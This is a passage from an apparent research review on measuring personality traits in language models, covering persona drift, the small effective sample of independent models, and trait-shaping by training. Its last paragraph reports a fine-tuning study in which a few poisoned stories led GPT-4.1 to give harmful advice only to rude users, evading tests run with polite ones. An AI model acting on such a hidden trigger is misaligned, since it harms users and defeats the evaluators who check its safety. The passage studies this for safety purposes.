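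The chatbots' word counts suggest less flexibility. In all four settings, including the angry dispute, agreeable chatbots scored about 10.3 for positive emotion words and disagreeable ones about 4.6. The judge was given the setting, so some of the variation it reported may reflect expectations about how people behave there.

Long conversations can also move a model away from its usual character. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, the three models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but drifted when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variance in the model's position along the assistant direction, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The drift therefore seems to depend more on the current message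 than on a gradual change of character. Side effects measured on short factual questions may not occur in a conversation about grief.

### Too few independent models

Psychologists can study thousands of people who mostly grew up in different families. Researchers who correlate traits across existing models have a much smaller pool, in which many models share a base model, training text or a developer. If n models come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same family, the effective number of independent models is roughly

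n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues tested came from 49 families, or about five per family. If ρ, the correlation between models in the same family, were 0.8, the 244 models would provide about as much information as 58 independent ones. Chance alone would then typically produce correlations of about 0.13 between unrelated traits, instead of the 0.06 expected with 244 independent models. The effective number of models could be even lower than 58, because different families also learn from much of the same web text.

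Developers also choose many of the traits. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes post-training designed to build particular traits, values and manners into a model's weights. According to Anthropic's short introduction to the *persona selection model*, the company trains Claude to be warm and empathetic and to have good character. Shared aims like these can make traits correlate across models, as in the earlier example of politeness and accuracy.

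Users' preferences can have the same effect without anyone planning it. In *PRISM-X* (2026), fine-tuning on people's preferences raised sycophancy by 0.50 points on a 10-point scale, relationship-seeking by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46. A factor analysis of models with different amounts of this training might group the three traits into one factor, but that factor would only reflect what people reward.

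Experiments that train copies of one model, such as the adapter studies, avoid most of this problem, but their results may apply only to that model.

### A useful prediction and a misleading one

Most people would guess that a colleague who visibly enjoys spreadsheets and finds emotional conversations draining also prefers logic puzzles to romance novels. *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which a helper showed the same reactions to spreadsheets and emotional conversations, but only through body language. The model then chose logic tasks over requests for comforting books and films 61% of the time, compared with 36% after training on neutral stories. Neither kind of task appeared in the training stories. The human analogy correctly predicted the direction of this change, but it worked less well in reverse, since stories about a helper who disliked spreadsheets lowered the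 figure only to 32%.

Suppose a colleague secretly gives dangerous advice to people who insult him. Few of us would trust his advice even if we were polite to him, because we would think him vindictive. The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helper doing the same. The model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A developer who expected any malice to show up with every user, and so tested the model only with polite ones, would have concluded that it was safe.
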